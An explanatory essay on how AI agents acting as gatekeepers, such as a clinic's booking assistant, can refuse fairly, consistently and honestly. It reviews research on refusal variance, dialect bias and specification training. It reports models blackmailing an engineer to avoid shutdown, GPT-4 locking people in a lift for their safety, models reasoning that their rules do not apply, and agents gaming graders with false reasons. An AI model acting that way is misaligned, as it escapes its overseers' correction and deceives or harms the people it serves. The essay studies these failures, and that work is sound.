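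The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this makes the principle of treating like cases alike redundant. Once the clinic has said which facts qualify someone for a Friday slot, anyone with those facts should get one. If Chidi qualifies, he has a complaint whether or not Dina got a slot. If neither of them qualifies, the clinic made a mistake in Dina's favour, and the Gallaher case showed that English law wouldn't oblige a public body to repeat it.

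Westen's argument works well when everyone who qualifies can have what they ask for, but less well when there is one slot. If Dina and Chidi qualify equally, either booking at the clinic is permissible by itself. But suppose the agent chose Dina because she spells better. Chidi can then complain that his claim counted for less than Dina's equal one, and he can't state that complaint without mentioning her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), called cases like this comparative because what someone is due depends on how others fare.

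The scientist doesn't owe a meeting to students she doesn't know. If she sees one on a whim and refuses another just like him, she hasn't undervalued any claim the second student had. She would wrong him if she refused him because of his race, but that reason would be just as bad if nobody else had written to her. So when each decision is permissible on its own, treating similar people differently seems to wrong them mainly when they have claims on the same thing.

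Answering one user's request usually doesn't prevent a general-purpose assistant from answering another's. If it answers one user's harmless question about medicine and refuses another's, the refusal is a mistake, because it could have answered both. Comparing the two responses is still useful, because the refused user might not otherwise discover the mistake.

### How often chance decides

An agent that draws its words by chance can give Dina and Chidi different answers even if they send identical messages. If it refuses a request with probability p, the chance that it refuses exactly one of two people is:

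2p(1 − p)

The formula adds the chance that it refuses only Dina to the chance that it refuses only Chidi. At p = 0.1, they get different answers 18% of the time. The clinic could reduce this by running the agent five times on each request and following the majority. If the runs are independent, the results are:

| Chance that one run refuses | Two people get different answers | Chance that the majority of five refuses | Two people get different answers under majority voting |
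|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 75% comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4.1 refused 75 of the 100 times it was asked to repeat the Wikipedia page on anti-abortion movements. A majority vote would make its answers to this request more alike, but mostly by refusing more people, and if refusing is a mistake, more people would be wrongly refused.

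An agent can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it misreads "I can only do Fridays" every time. Voting across five runs of one model can remove errors that come from chance, but not errors that all five runs share because they have the same training.

### The same mistake at every clinic

Shared errors do more damage when many gatekeepers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 carers each try ten clinics, and every clinic wrongly refuses 10% of them:

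| | Wrong refusals in total | Carers refused at least once | Carers refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics make independent errors | About 1,000 | About 650 | Almost certainly none |
| The clinics share a model and its errors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Each clinic is equally accurate in both rows, but when they share a model, 100 carers can't get a scan anywhere.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary algorithms are wrong because of such exclusion. They discuss employers and lenders. On their account, the most plausible complaint about an arbitrary decision is that it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a lender's software rejects people who would have repaid. But a lender doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. An isolated arbitrary refusal therefore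 wrongs nobody, unless the lender has also, for example, broken a promise or discriminated by race.

When the same flaw shuts someone out of most jobs or loans, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary criterion can't provide one. Creel and Hellman add that even a criterion that helps the employer may not justify excluding someone so widely, and that competing companies can exclude the same people if their systems learned from the same data.

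Their premise applies better to the scientist than to the clinic. She can choose whom to meet by any criterion, however odd, but the clinic distributes care for its patients' benefit and owes each of them consideration. If the clinic's agent refuses Chidi because of a quirk in how the agent reads messages, the clinic has wronged him, even if every other clinic in the city would take him.

Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. Fewer people would then be refused everywhere, but two identical applications could get different answers by design. A clinic could avoid some of this conflict by reading referrals with a different model from the ones nearby clinics use, while applying its own rule consistently.

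When a request should be refused, inconsistency among assistants is dangerous because the requester can keep trying. If ten assistants each independently refuse a poisoner 90% of the time, he has a 65% chance of getting help from at least one. He has the same chance if he asks one such assistant ten times. But if every assistant refuses requests about a pathogen, an honest vaccine researcher can't get help from any of them. On Creel and Hellman's view, uniform refusal therefore needs a justification, and the number of people the pathogen could kill is a strong one.

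### Lotteries and accidents

If Dina and Chidi have equal claims to one scan slot, consistency can't mean giving them both the same result. John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. If a television company offered to pay the clinic to film Dina's scan, the clinic would have a reason to book her, but she would have no stronger claim. For Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Nobody can divide a scan, but a lottery can treat Dina and Chidi alike by giving them equal chances of one, which partly makes up for the loser's unmet claim.

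Taken literally, proportion might require a weighted lottery when claims are unequal. If Ben's claim were four times as strong as Ada's, he would have an 80% chance and she would have 20%. The clinic would then sometimes scan a routine patient while an urgent one waited. Broome avoids this result because he thinks fairness is only one consideration. On his account, fairness concerns how well the clinic meets each person's claim compared with other people's, so leaving the slot empty would be perfectly fair but obviously foolish. The clinic also has reason to meet the greatest need, so it can give Ben the slot without a lottery and save lotteries for claims that are equal or nearly so. The court in the Holmes housing case similarly accepted drawing lots among equally qualified applicants.

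A clinic that holds a lottery first judges that the claims are equal. It then gives each person the same odds, draws once and can tell the loser that chance decided. An agent's random sampling doesn't guarantee any of this. The agent may refuse Ben even though his claim is stronger. Its odds can shift with a patient's wording, and anyone who asks again gets another draw. It may also tell Chidi that he lost because he expressed a preference, even though another run would have given him the slot. A clinic that wants a lottery should have ordinary software draw the names and record the result.

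### What researchers have measured

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much chance affects refusals. Four small open models each received 876 harmful prompts 20 times. Only two settings changed: the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, and the temperature, which controls how far the model strays from its most probable wording. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. With the temperature at zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% still did, probably because of errors by the AI judge that sorted the answers and tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers.

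These figures overstate how often two users would get different answers. One unusual answer in 20 is enough for a prompt to count as mixed, but two people sending that prompt would get different answers only about 10% of the time. The variation was concentrated in requests where the boundaries were unclear. In a closer look at one model, answers to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied.

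Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 5.6% of the pages, sometimes repeating them and sometimes refusing, and GPT-5 was inconsistent on 2%. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60% without any announcement. The topic covers only about ten pages, so chance may explain part of the rise. A developer can have good reasons to change what its models refuse, but people who rely on a model can't adjust to a change they don't know about.

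DeepSeek's model was the most consistent over time, with mixed answers on at most 0.2% of pages. Ranking the models by consistency alone would put it first, even though it refused about 31% of pages on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested the effect of wording with about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of them. But 41% of Mistral's refusals were scored as seriously inconsistent with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The score combines several measures of how differently a model processes two prompts, so it doesn't mean that rewording would have reversed 41% of the refusals. The results suggest that wording can matter much more for one model than for another with the same refusal rate.

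Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, withheld information more often from users whose stated biographies suggested little education or weak English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts that only implied it through dialect. They asked two models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a biography such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

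One of the models, Qwen, never refused. With the other, Gemma 3 12B, saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while saying "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. Almost all of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and not statements that the model wouldn't help. Each version went out with about 2,200 prompts, and this is how many Gemma evaded in four of them:

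| How the user wrote | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Standard English, stating that he was Black | 630 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Singapore English, no biography | 16 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses a model's safeguards. But users of African American English did slightly worse than users of standard English who gave no biography, so most of the difference seems to come from the biography. The researchers also wrote the dialect prompts themselves, with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

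Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, give a reason not to generalise from one model. They gave 16 open models 15 different personas, such as a Black person or a Christian, and had them do harmless tasks in nine phrasings. On sensitive tasks, the models refused much more often with some personas than with others. But the choice of model and task mattered more, and personas generally mattered less in more capable models. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas.

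*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and language models answer questions such as whether a patient can manage at home or should come in. When the patient's gender or the style of writing changed but the clinical facts didn't, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did. A clinic therefore can't assume that replacing its receptionists with an agent will make its decisions more consistent.

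The language of a request can matter too. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), models asked to rewrite hate speech in harmless terms wrongly refused much more often in Spanish and seldom in Chinese. The study suggests that they may have been missing the abuse in Chinese. Models also protect some groups more than others. According to *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they most often refused requests aimed at Jews and Muslims, and least often those aimed at Taoists.

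Most of the models in these studies are small, and the rest are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for an agent a clinic buys today. The clinic would have to test its own agent with invented requests, as it would to test the agent's explanations, but here it would vary the names and writing styles.

### A thousand people with the same message

Askell and colleagues suggest a way for Claude to be consistent without a detailed rule for every request. So many people write to Claude that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". It should therefore imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response across all of them. In their example, the senders ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably answer. It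 should be more hesitant if they ask for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home. Wording can therefore be a relevant difference between requests when it changes what the person is asking for or who is likely to be asking.

Whether such a policy does more good than harm depends on the stakes. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, and an answer would give 999 of them one unit of benefit each, while the other person would misuse it. Answering does more good than harm if the misuse causes less than 999 units of harm. Misuse of instructions for making a pathogen could easily cause more, and Askell and colleagues accept that some tasks are too dangerous even if only one sender in a million could use them to do harm. They would allow other tasks even if most senders meant harm, provided the possible harm was small or the benefit to everyone else was large.

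But this method treats people alike when they send the same words, even if they differ in ways that matter. The vaccine researcher can complain that the policy ignores the difference between him and a poisoner, even though both get the same answer.

English courts have had to reconcile the use of policies with the duty to consider individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a policy, and even to apply it as a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

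An agent can do something similar because the crowd it imagines depends on everything in the conversation. When Chidi explains that he looks after a parent, the agent should think of the people who would give that explanation, not everyone who asks for a Friday. This works when most people tell the truth or the clinic can check. It doesn't help the vaccine researcher, because the assistant still can't tell the researcher from a poisoner.

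Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation. They see a stronger case for rules when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. The evidence about names and writing style is another reason for the clinic to let ordinary software apply the booking rule, and to use the agent's judgment only to understand what patients have told it.

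### Chidi's Friday

Suppose 1,000 patients with routine referrals tell the clinic in a year that they can only do Fridays. Of these, 300 really can't come on another day, and the other 700 would just prefer not to. After the urgent cases, 100 Friday slots are left for this group. The clinic is willing to change its rule to favour people who have no other day, and it draws lots among those with equal priority. It could adopt any of these policies:

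| Policy | Patients with priority | Slots that go to people who need a Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the sentence as a preference | None | About 30 |
| Treat the sentence as a need | 1,000 | About 30 |
| Ask why, and favour those who say that no other day is possible | 400, if 100 of them exaggerate | About 75 |

All three policies treat identical messages the same way. But believing everyone helps the carers no more than believing nobody, because priority has no effect when everyone has it. If the agent asks one question, more than twice as many slots go to people who need them.

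Chidi and Dina would each have a one in four chance of a Friday slot. If Chidi loses, the clinic can honestly tell him that his claim was as good as Dina's and that he lost by chance. It should then treat the next carer the same way.

The agent still has to listen for facts that the policy didn't anticipate. Chidi might mention that his father is going into respite care for a week in June, which would leave Chidi free every day that week. An attentive agent would offer him the Wednesday, but one that had recorded him as available only on Fridays might keep entering him in the draw. Once the agent has learned that carers sometimes have such weeks, it should ask Dina whether she has one too.

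## How could these duties be written down and trained into an agent?

If the clinic wants an agent that refuses openly, gives its real reasons, listens to objections and treats equal requests equally, someone has to write those aims down in enough detail for a language model to follow, get the model to follow them, and check whether it does. Developers already train released models on written specifications. The clinic's draft rules, decision record and scoring scheme are proposals, although researchers have tried some parts of them separately.

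### Draft rules for the clinic

The clinic's specification could have six clauses:

1. Trigger: the rules apply when the agent turns down all or part of a request. They also apply when it offers a routine patient a date more than a week later than the patient asked for, or an urgent patient any later date.
2. Before deciding: the agent accepts requests for a slot until a published deadline and opens every referral. If a message could express either a need or a preference, it asks which. Staff deal with anyone who can't safely wait for the deadline.
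3. Priority: urgent referrals come first, then patients who can't come on any other day, then everyone else. Within each group, the earlier day of request wins, and the booking software draws lots between requests made on the same day.
4. Refusal: the agent tells the patient that the answer is no, which rule it applied, what it recorded about them, why another request came first, and how to object.
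5. Silence: the agent reveals nothing about another patient except their priority group. It may withhold another reason only if the clinic has listed it as confidential, and then it tells the patient that it is withholding something. It never gives a false reason or promises something it can't do.
6. Challenges: if a patient offers a relevant fact that isn't in the record, the agent adds it and the software compares all the requests again. Repetition doesn't reopen the decision, and neither do facts that the rules ignore. A patient can always ask for a member of staff, who answers by the next evening.

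The third clause goes by the day of the request, not the minute, so a patient whose own AI agent applies within a second gains no advantage over one who phones at lunchtime. Under the sixth clause, the agent compares what a patient says with the record, not with the conversation. If Chidi said he can't do other days but the agent recorded this as a preference, then when he repeats it he is telling the clinic something its record lacks, and the agent has to act on it.

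Other gatekeepers need different drafts. Four short rules could be enough for the scientist's agent: reply promptly, tell no lies, summarise requests accurately, and ask her before turning away anyone she has obligations to. An assistant that refuses the vaccine researcher needs a clause that is almost the reverse of the sixth, because it can't check anything he types about himself.

### The decision record

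For Friday's slot, the clinic's record might look like this:

| | Ada | Chidi | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of request | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| What the patient wrote | "This Friday, if you can" | "I can only do Fridays" | "My doctor says it's urgent" |
| What the agent took it to mean | Any day will do | Prefers Friday | Any day will do |
| Did the agent ask? | No need | No | No need |
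| Doctor's mark on the referral | Routine | Routine | Urgent |
| Priority group | Third | Third | First |
| Result | Tuesday, in three weeks | No Friday slot | Friday slot |
| Reason recorded by the software | An urgent referral came first | An urgent referral came first | The only urgent referral |

The clinic would also keep the messages that the agent sent and note which versions of the rules and the model it was using.

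The record keeps the patient's words and the agent's reading of them in separate rows, so anyone who opens it can see that the agent broke the second clause in Chidi's case. His message could be read two ways, and the agent didn't ask which he meant. Correcting the entry would move him to the second group. He still wouldn't get this Friday's slot, but he would go ahead of Ada for the next one.

The booking software fills in the last row when it picks Ben, so the agent doesn't have to guess the reason later. Chidi may see his own column and learn that an urgent referral came first. A reviewer has to see all three columns, because otherwise nobody could notice that Ben's mark looks wrong. Since the record contains medical details, the clinic should delete it once the time for objections has passed.

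### What the clinic has to supply

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's specification describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. The clinic has to make the same distinction. The model can tell Chidi the answer is no, ask what he meant, keep quiet about Ben and pass on the recorded reason, but the clinic has to provide a log the agent can't edit, a waiting list, and a reviewer with the authority to move a booking.

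An agent that lacks the means to keep its promises can refuse covertly without intending to deceive. For example, an agent that starts every conversation afresh can't keep a promise to watch for a Friday slot. If the clinic adds a waiting list and lets the agent put Chidi on it, it can do so through the list. The agent also shouldn't tell him that a member of staff will answer by tomorrow evening unless the booking system shows that one is on duty. If the clinic has no reviewer, the agent should tell him that it has nobody to pass him to.

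### How models read the same rule differently

A rule that seems clear to its writer may not be clear to a model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The operator had heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

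He and colleagues then asked five open models whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's rules for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed more than 85% of the time on one of the most disputed rules, which required answers to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. Part of the disagreement may come from applying such a broad rule to chats that have little to do with it. Even so, "treat patients fairly" would be too vague a clause for the clinic.

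Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, generally reduced the disagreement. For some rules, though, only a few of the twelve approaches that He and colleagues tried made a difference.

Clear rules can also conflict with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and gave them to 12 models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Graders faulted all five models in 0.7% of cases where they answered alike, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed most. The higher figure suggests that in some of those cases no answer could satisfy every rule. One conflict was between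 assuming that users have good intentions and avoiding harm, as in the vaccine researcher's case.

The graders were three leading models from that period, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time on whether an answer complied. In one case they passed both bare refusals and refusals that offered alternatives, because the specification didn't distinguish between them. OpenAI has since revised its specification, but the clinic would face the same problem if its rules didn't state what a refusal must contain, because a grader would have no basis for preferring a helpful one.

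One remedy is to write the definitions in much more detail. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had models label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. They replaced one-paragraph definitions with long documents full of worked edge cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. Three leading models reading the same document also agreed with each other more often than three people did. For non-violent crime, the models disagreed on 84 conversations in 1,000, and the people disagreed on 301.

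Berlin and Swanda looked for gaps in a definition by having models from different companies apply it to real conversations. For each case where the models disagreed, a person approved a ruling. The clinic could do the same with invented messages. If three models disagreed about "Fridays are best because of Dad", the clinic would add that sentence to its examples and state what the agent should do.

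Labelling content is easier than dealing with a disappointed patient, and models can agree on a bad rule. Length is also a problem, because a 300-line booking rule is no use to Ada. The formula in He et al. for a good set of rules minimises the worst disagreement over any case, with an added penalty for faults such as excessive length. The clinic could publish the six clauses and keep the worked examples in an appendix.

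### From rules to behaviour

The clinic can try the simplest method itself, which is to put the clauses into the agent's instructions. Training changes the model, so it is a job for the developer, or for a vendor that adapts the developer's model. A typical sequence has five steps:

1. Someone, often another model, writes thousands of requests, including many that the agent should refuse.
2. A model answers them with the specification in front of it.
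3. A grader, usually also a model, marks each answer against a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains. The developer throws away the poor answers.
4. The developer removes the specification from the examples and trains the model to produce the good answers without it. This is supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model answers new requests, the grader scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

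OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a version of this sequence that the company used for its first reasoning models. Earlier methods used the written rules only to produce the grades, so the model had to work out the rules from examples. In deliberative alignment, the examples include reasoning that cites the relevant rules, so the model learns the text of the rules and how to apply them. People don't have to write the example answers by hand. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted more attempts to get around its rules than earlier models did, and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests.

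Safe-completion training, which OpenAI built on this and used for GPT-5, changes what the last step rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of the problem it addresses. The older o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about setting off a firework compound from a distance, but refused a more sinister request for exactly the same information. It had learned to judge how the request sounded instead of what the answer would contain. In the new method, the score for each answer is:

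r = h × s

Here s measures how safe the answer is and h how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer scores 0, however helpful it is. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it refuses with clear reasons and useful alternatives.

Human reviewers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in training research away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives.

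### Scoring one refusal

The clinic's vendor could adapt the formula by replacing safety with honesty and discretion. Let c be the share of the fourth clause's five parts that a message contains. Let t be 1 if everything in the message matches the record and it reveals nothing it shouldn't about another patient, and 0 otherwise. The score is c × t. Here are five messages to Chidi:

| Message | c | t | Score |
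|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, we can't offer you a Friday." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "I'll keep looking for a Friday for you", with no waiting list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A full notice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A full notice that also names Ben's illness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A full notice that falsely says the slot went to whoever asked first | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the vendor averaged the two marks instead of multiplying them, the last two messages would each score 0.5, and the agent would learn that it can get half marks for a lie.

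The clinic's grader needs to see the decision record as well as the request and the message. The last message reads well and contains all five parts, so a grader that saw only the message would give it full marks. Yuan and colleagues' graders judged each answer from the request and the answer alone, which is enough to decide whether a text is dangerous but not whether a stated reason is true.

### Does it help to teach the reasons?

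A vendor could produce thousands of well-written refusals and train the agent to imitate them. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that this may not be enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with tests that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong in a fictional situation, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it gave in:

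| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also discusses its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, using a tenth as much text as the second row | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in those examples the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. A model trained on them also did better in a broader automated audit. By contrast, training on situations like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test but didn't improve audit results. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misconduct went back up to 19%.

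Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

By analogy, the clinic's vendor could add conversations in which a receptionist asks how to turn a patient down, and the agent explains why the patient needs to know what is in the file. Nobody knows yet whether that would work, because blackmail is very different from booking scans. Kutasov and colleagues also note that they used particular test situations and one company's models, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed score.

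The reasons themselves may not have made the difference, either. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. When each training example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a filler sentence that never mentioned boxes also raised the figure, from 10.3% to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this.

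Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a clearer limit. They taught a small open model the same five rules in three versions. One gave no reasons, one said that the model's constitution assigned the rules, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. Further training then rewarded the resulting models for breaking the rules, and all three learned to do so. The reasons made little difference. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules didn't apply to the case, compared with 34% for the original model after the same further training.

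The third version's reasons were odd, so the experiment doesn't show that good reasons are useless. But it does show a risk for the clinic. If a vendor trains an agent on the six clauses and later rewards it for patients' satisfaction, the agent may still cite the clauses but become good at arguing that Chidi is an exception. In the experiment, rewarding compliance with the original rules during the later training slowed one kind of rule-breaking but didn't prevent it.

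### Testing the agent

OpenAI tests its own models against its specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with its own rubric, that cover 225 points in the specification. A grader model scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. Pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with two later models at 84% and 87%. The conversations are simple and everyday, and they don't yet cover agents that take actions, so a booking agent would need its own tests.

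The clinic could test the agent with pairs of requests that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the patient's name or dialect, as researchers have already done with models that screen CVs. The clinic should count how often the result changes within a pair, allowing for chance. It also needs pairs that differ in something relevant, such as whether the request is marked urgent, because otherwise an agent that ignored everything about its patients would pass.

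A second test would check explanations by changing the inputs. Researchers usually change a factor and see whether the explanation mentions it. The clinic should also change the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. If the agent says that Ben got the slot because his referral was urgent, the tester marks the referral as routine and runs the booking again. Ben asked last, so he should now lose the slot. If he still gets it, the stated reason didn't decide the booking.

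In a third test, an invented patient would reply to a refusal in one of three ways:

- with a new fact, such as "I look after my father from Monday to Thursday"
- with repetition, such as "I really do need this appointment"
- with an irrelevant appeal, such as "I know the clinic's director".

Only the new fact should reopen the decision. Reopening means comparing the requests again, not necessarily changing the result. The tester could measure how often the agent reopens the decision after a new fact, then subtract how often it does so after repetition or after an irrelevant appeal, whichever is higher. An agent that reopens 90% of cases after a new fact, 5% after repetition and 10% after an irrelevant appeal scores 80 points. An agent that reopens every case, or none, scores zero.

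### What is likely to go wrong

An agent learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards reasons that sound humane, the agent will give them whether or not they affected its decision. Showing the grader the record helps, but the grader may miss the same problems as the agent. When Kutasov and colleagues used the model that normally scored Claude's answers to choose their training examples, the results were even worse than with a simple filter for good conduct. They think the scoring model was no better than Claude at judging how to behave in those situations. The clinic should therefore have people mark a sample of refusals and compare their marks with the grader's.

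An agent rewarded for explaining may also explain too much. A patient who asks for any day next week and gets Wednesday doesn't need to read the priority rules. The trigger in the first clause should prevent this, but only if the training examples include plenty of ordinary bookings with no added explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy's results are somewhat encouraging. They trained a model to consider animal welfare where it was relevant, and it still answered programming questions normally.

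Leaks are more serious. To explain why Chidi lost the slot, the agent has to know something about who got it, and a persistent patient may get it to reveal more than that person's priority group. In the safest design, the copy of the model that writes to Chidi receives only the line that the booking software recorded, never Ben's referral. To test this, the clinic can plant an unusual detail in an invented referral, have a different test patient ask about it in 50 different ways, and search the replies for it. If Chidi asks whether the slot went to his neighbour, the agent should decline to confirm or deny it, even when the guess is wrong. If it denied wrong guesses, declining to answer would show that a guess was right.

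Finally, the agent may behave well only in situations like those it trained on. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from Anthropic seven months earlier, is more hopeful, but the two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to the situations they tested, and warned that the methods could fail in others.

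A vendor can look for this problem by testing the agent in settings left out of its training. A vendor that trains its agent on clinics, for example, should test it on housing applications and the scientist's diary. Kutasov and colleagues found that even small changes to the training settings helped, such as giving the model tools it didn't need. Lindsey warns against relying only on a model's written reasoning to catch problems. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers will increasingly have to examine a model's internal activity as well, which a clinic can't do for itself.

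### Fixed rules or trained judgement

A clinic might ask whether it will still need six clauses as models improve, or could just tell its agent to be fair and considerate. OpenAI considers this question about its own specification and gives several reasons for keeping written rules. Published rules let people tell whether a refusal was intended or a mistake, and they give testers something to test against. A model also seldom has much information about the person it is talking to, and a rule can make up for some of what is missing. Finally, greater intelligence doesn't settle which value should take priority when two conflict.

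Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage from Claude's constitution in which the company says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in whether Claude knows how to be ethical in a particular situation. That skill matters at the clinic because no list will cover every way a patient might explain why they can only come on a Friday.

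The two approaches suit different clauses. Priority, honesty and other patients' privacy should be fixed rules, because patients rely on them and a clever argument shouldn't be able to change them. Working out what Chidi meant, and whether his reply contains anything new, requires judgement. The content of a refusal falls in between and could be a default that patients can change. If Ada writes that she only wants to know yes or no, the agent can leave out the rest and tell her she can ask for it.

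The scientist has to rely on her agent's judgement to choose among messages from strangers, but she could give it a fixed rule to always let through messages from her doctoral students. She could also check some of the messages it turned away.

OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its specification, can teach the wrong lesson, and can't cover every situation. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers describe how they make their models follow their specifications and report how far they succeed. A clinic could do the same on a smaller scale. If it published that its agent had given the wrong reason in three of the last hundred test refusals, Ada would know it was worth ringing to check.
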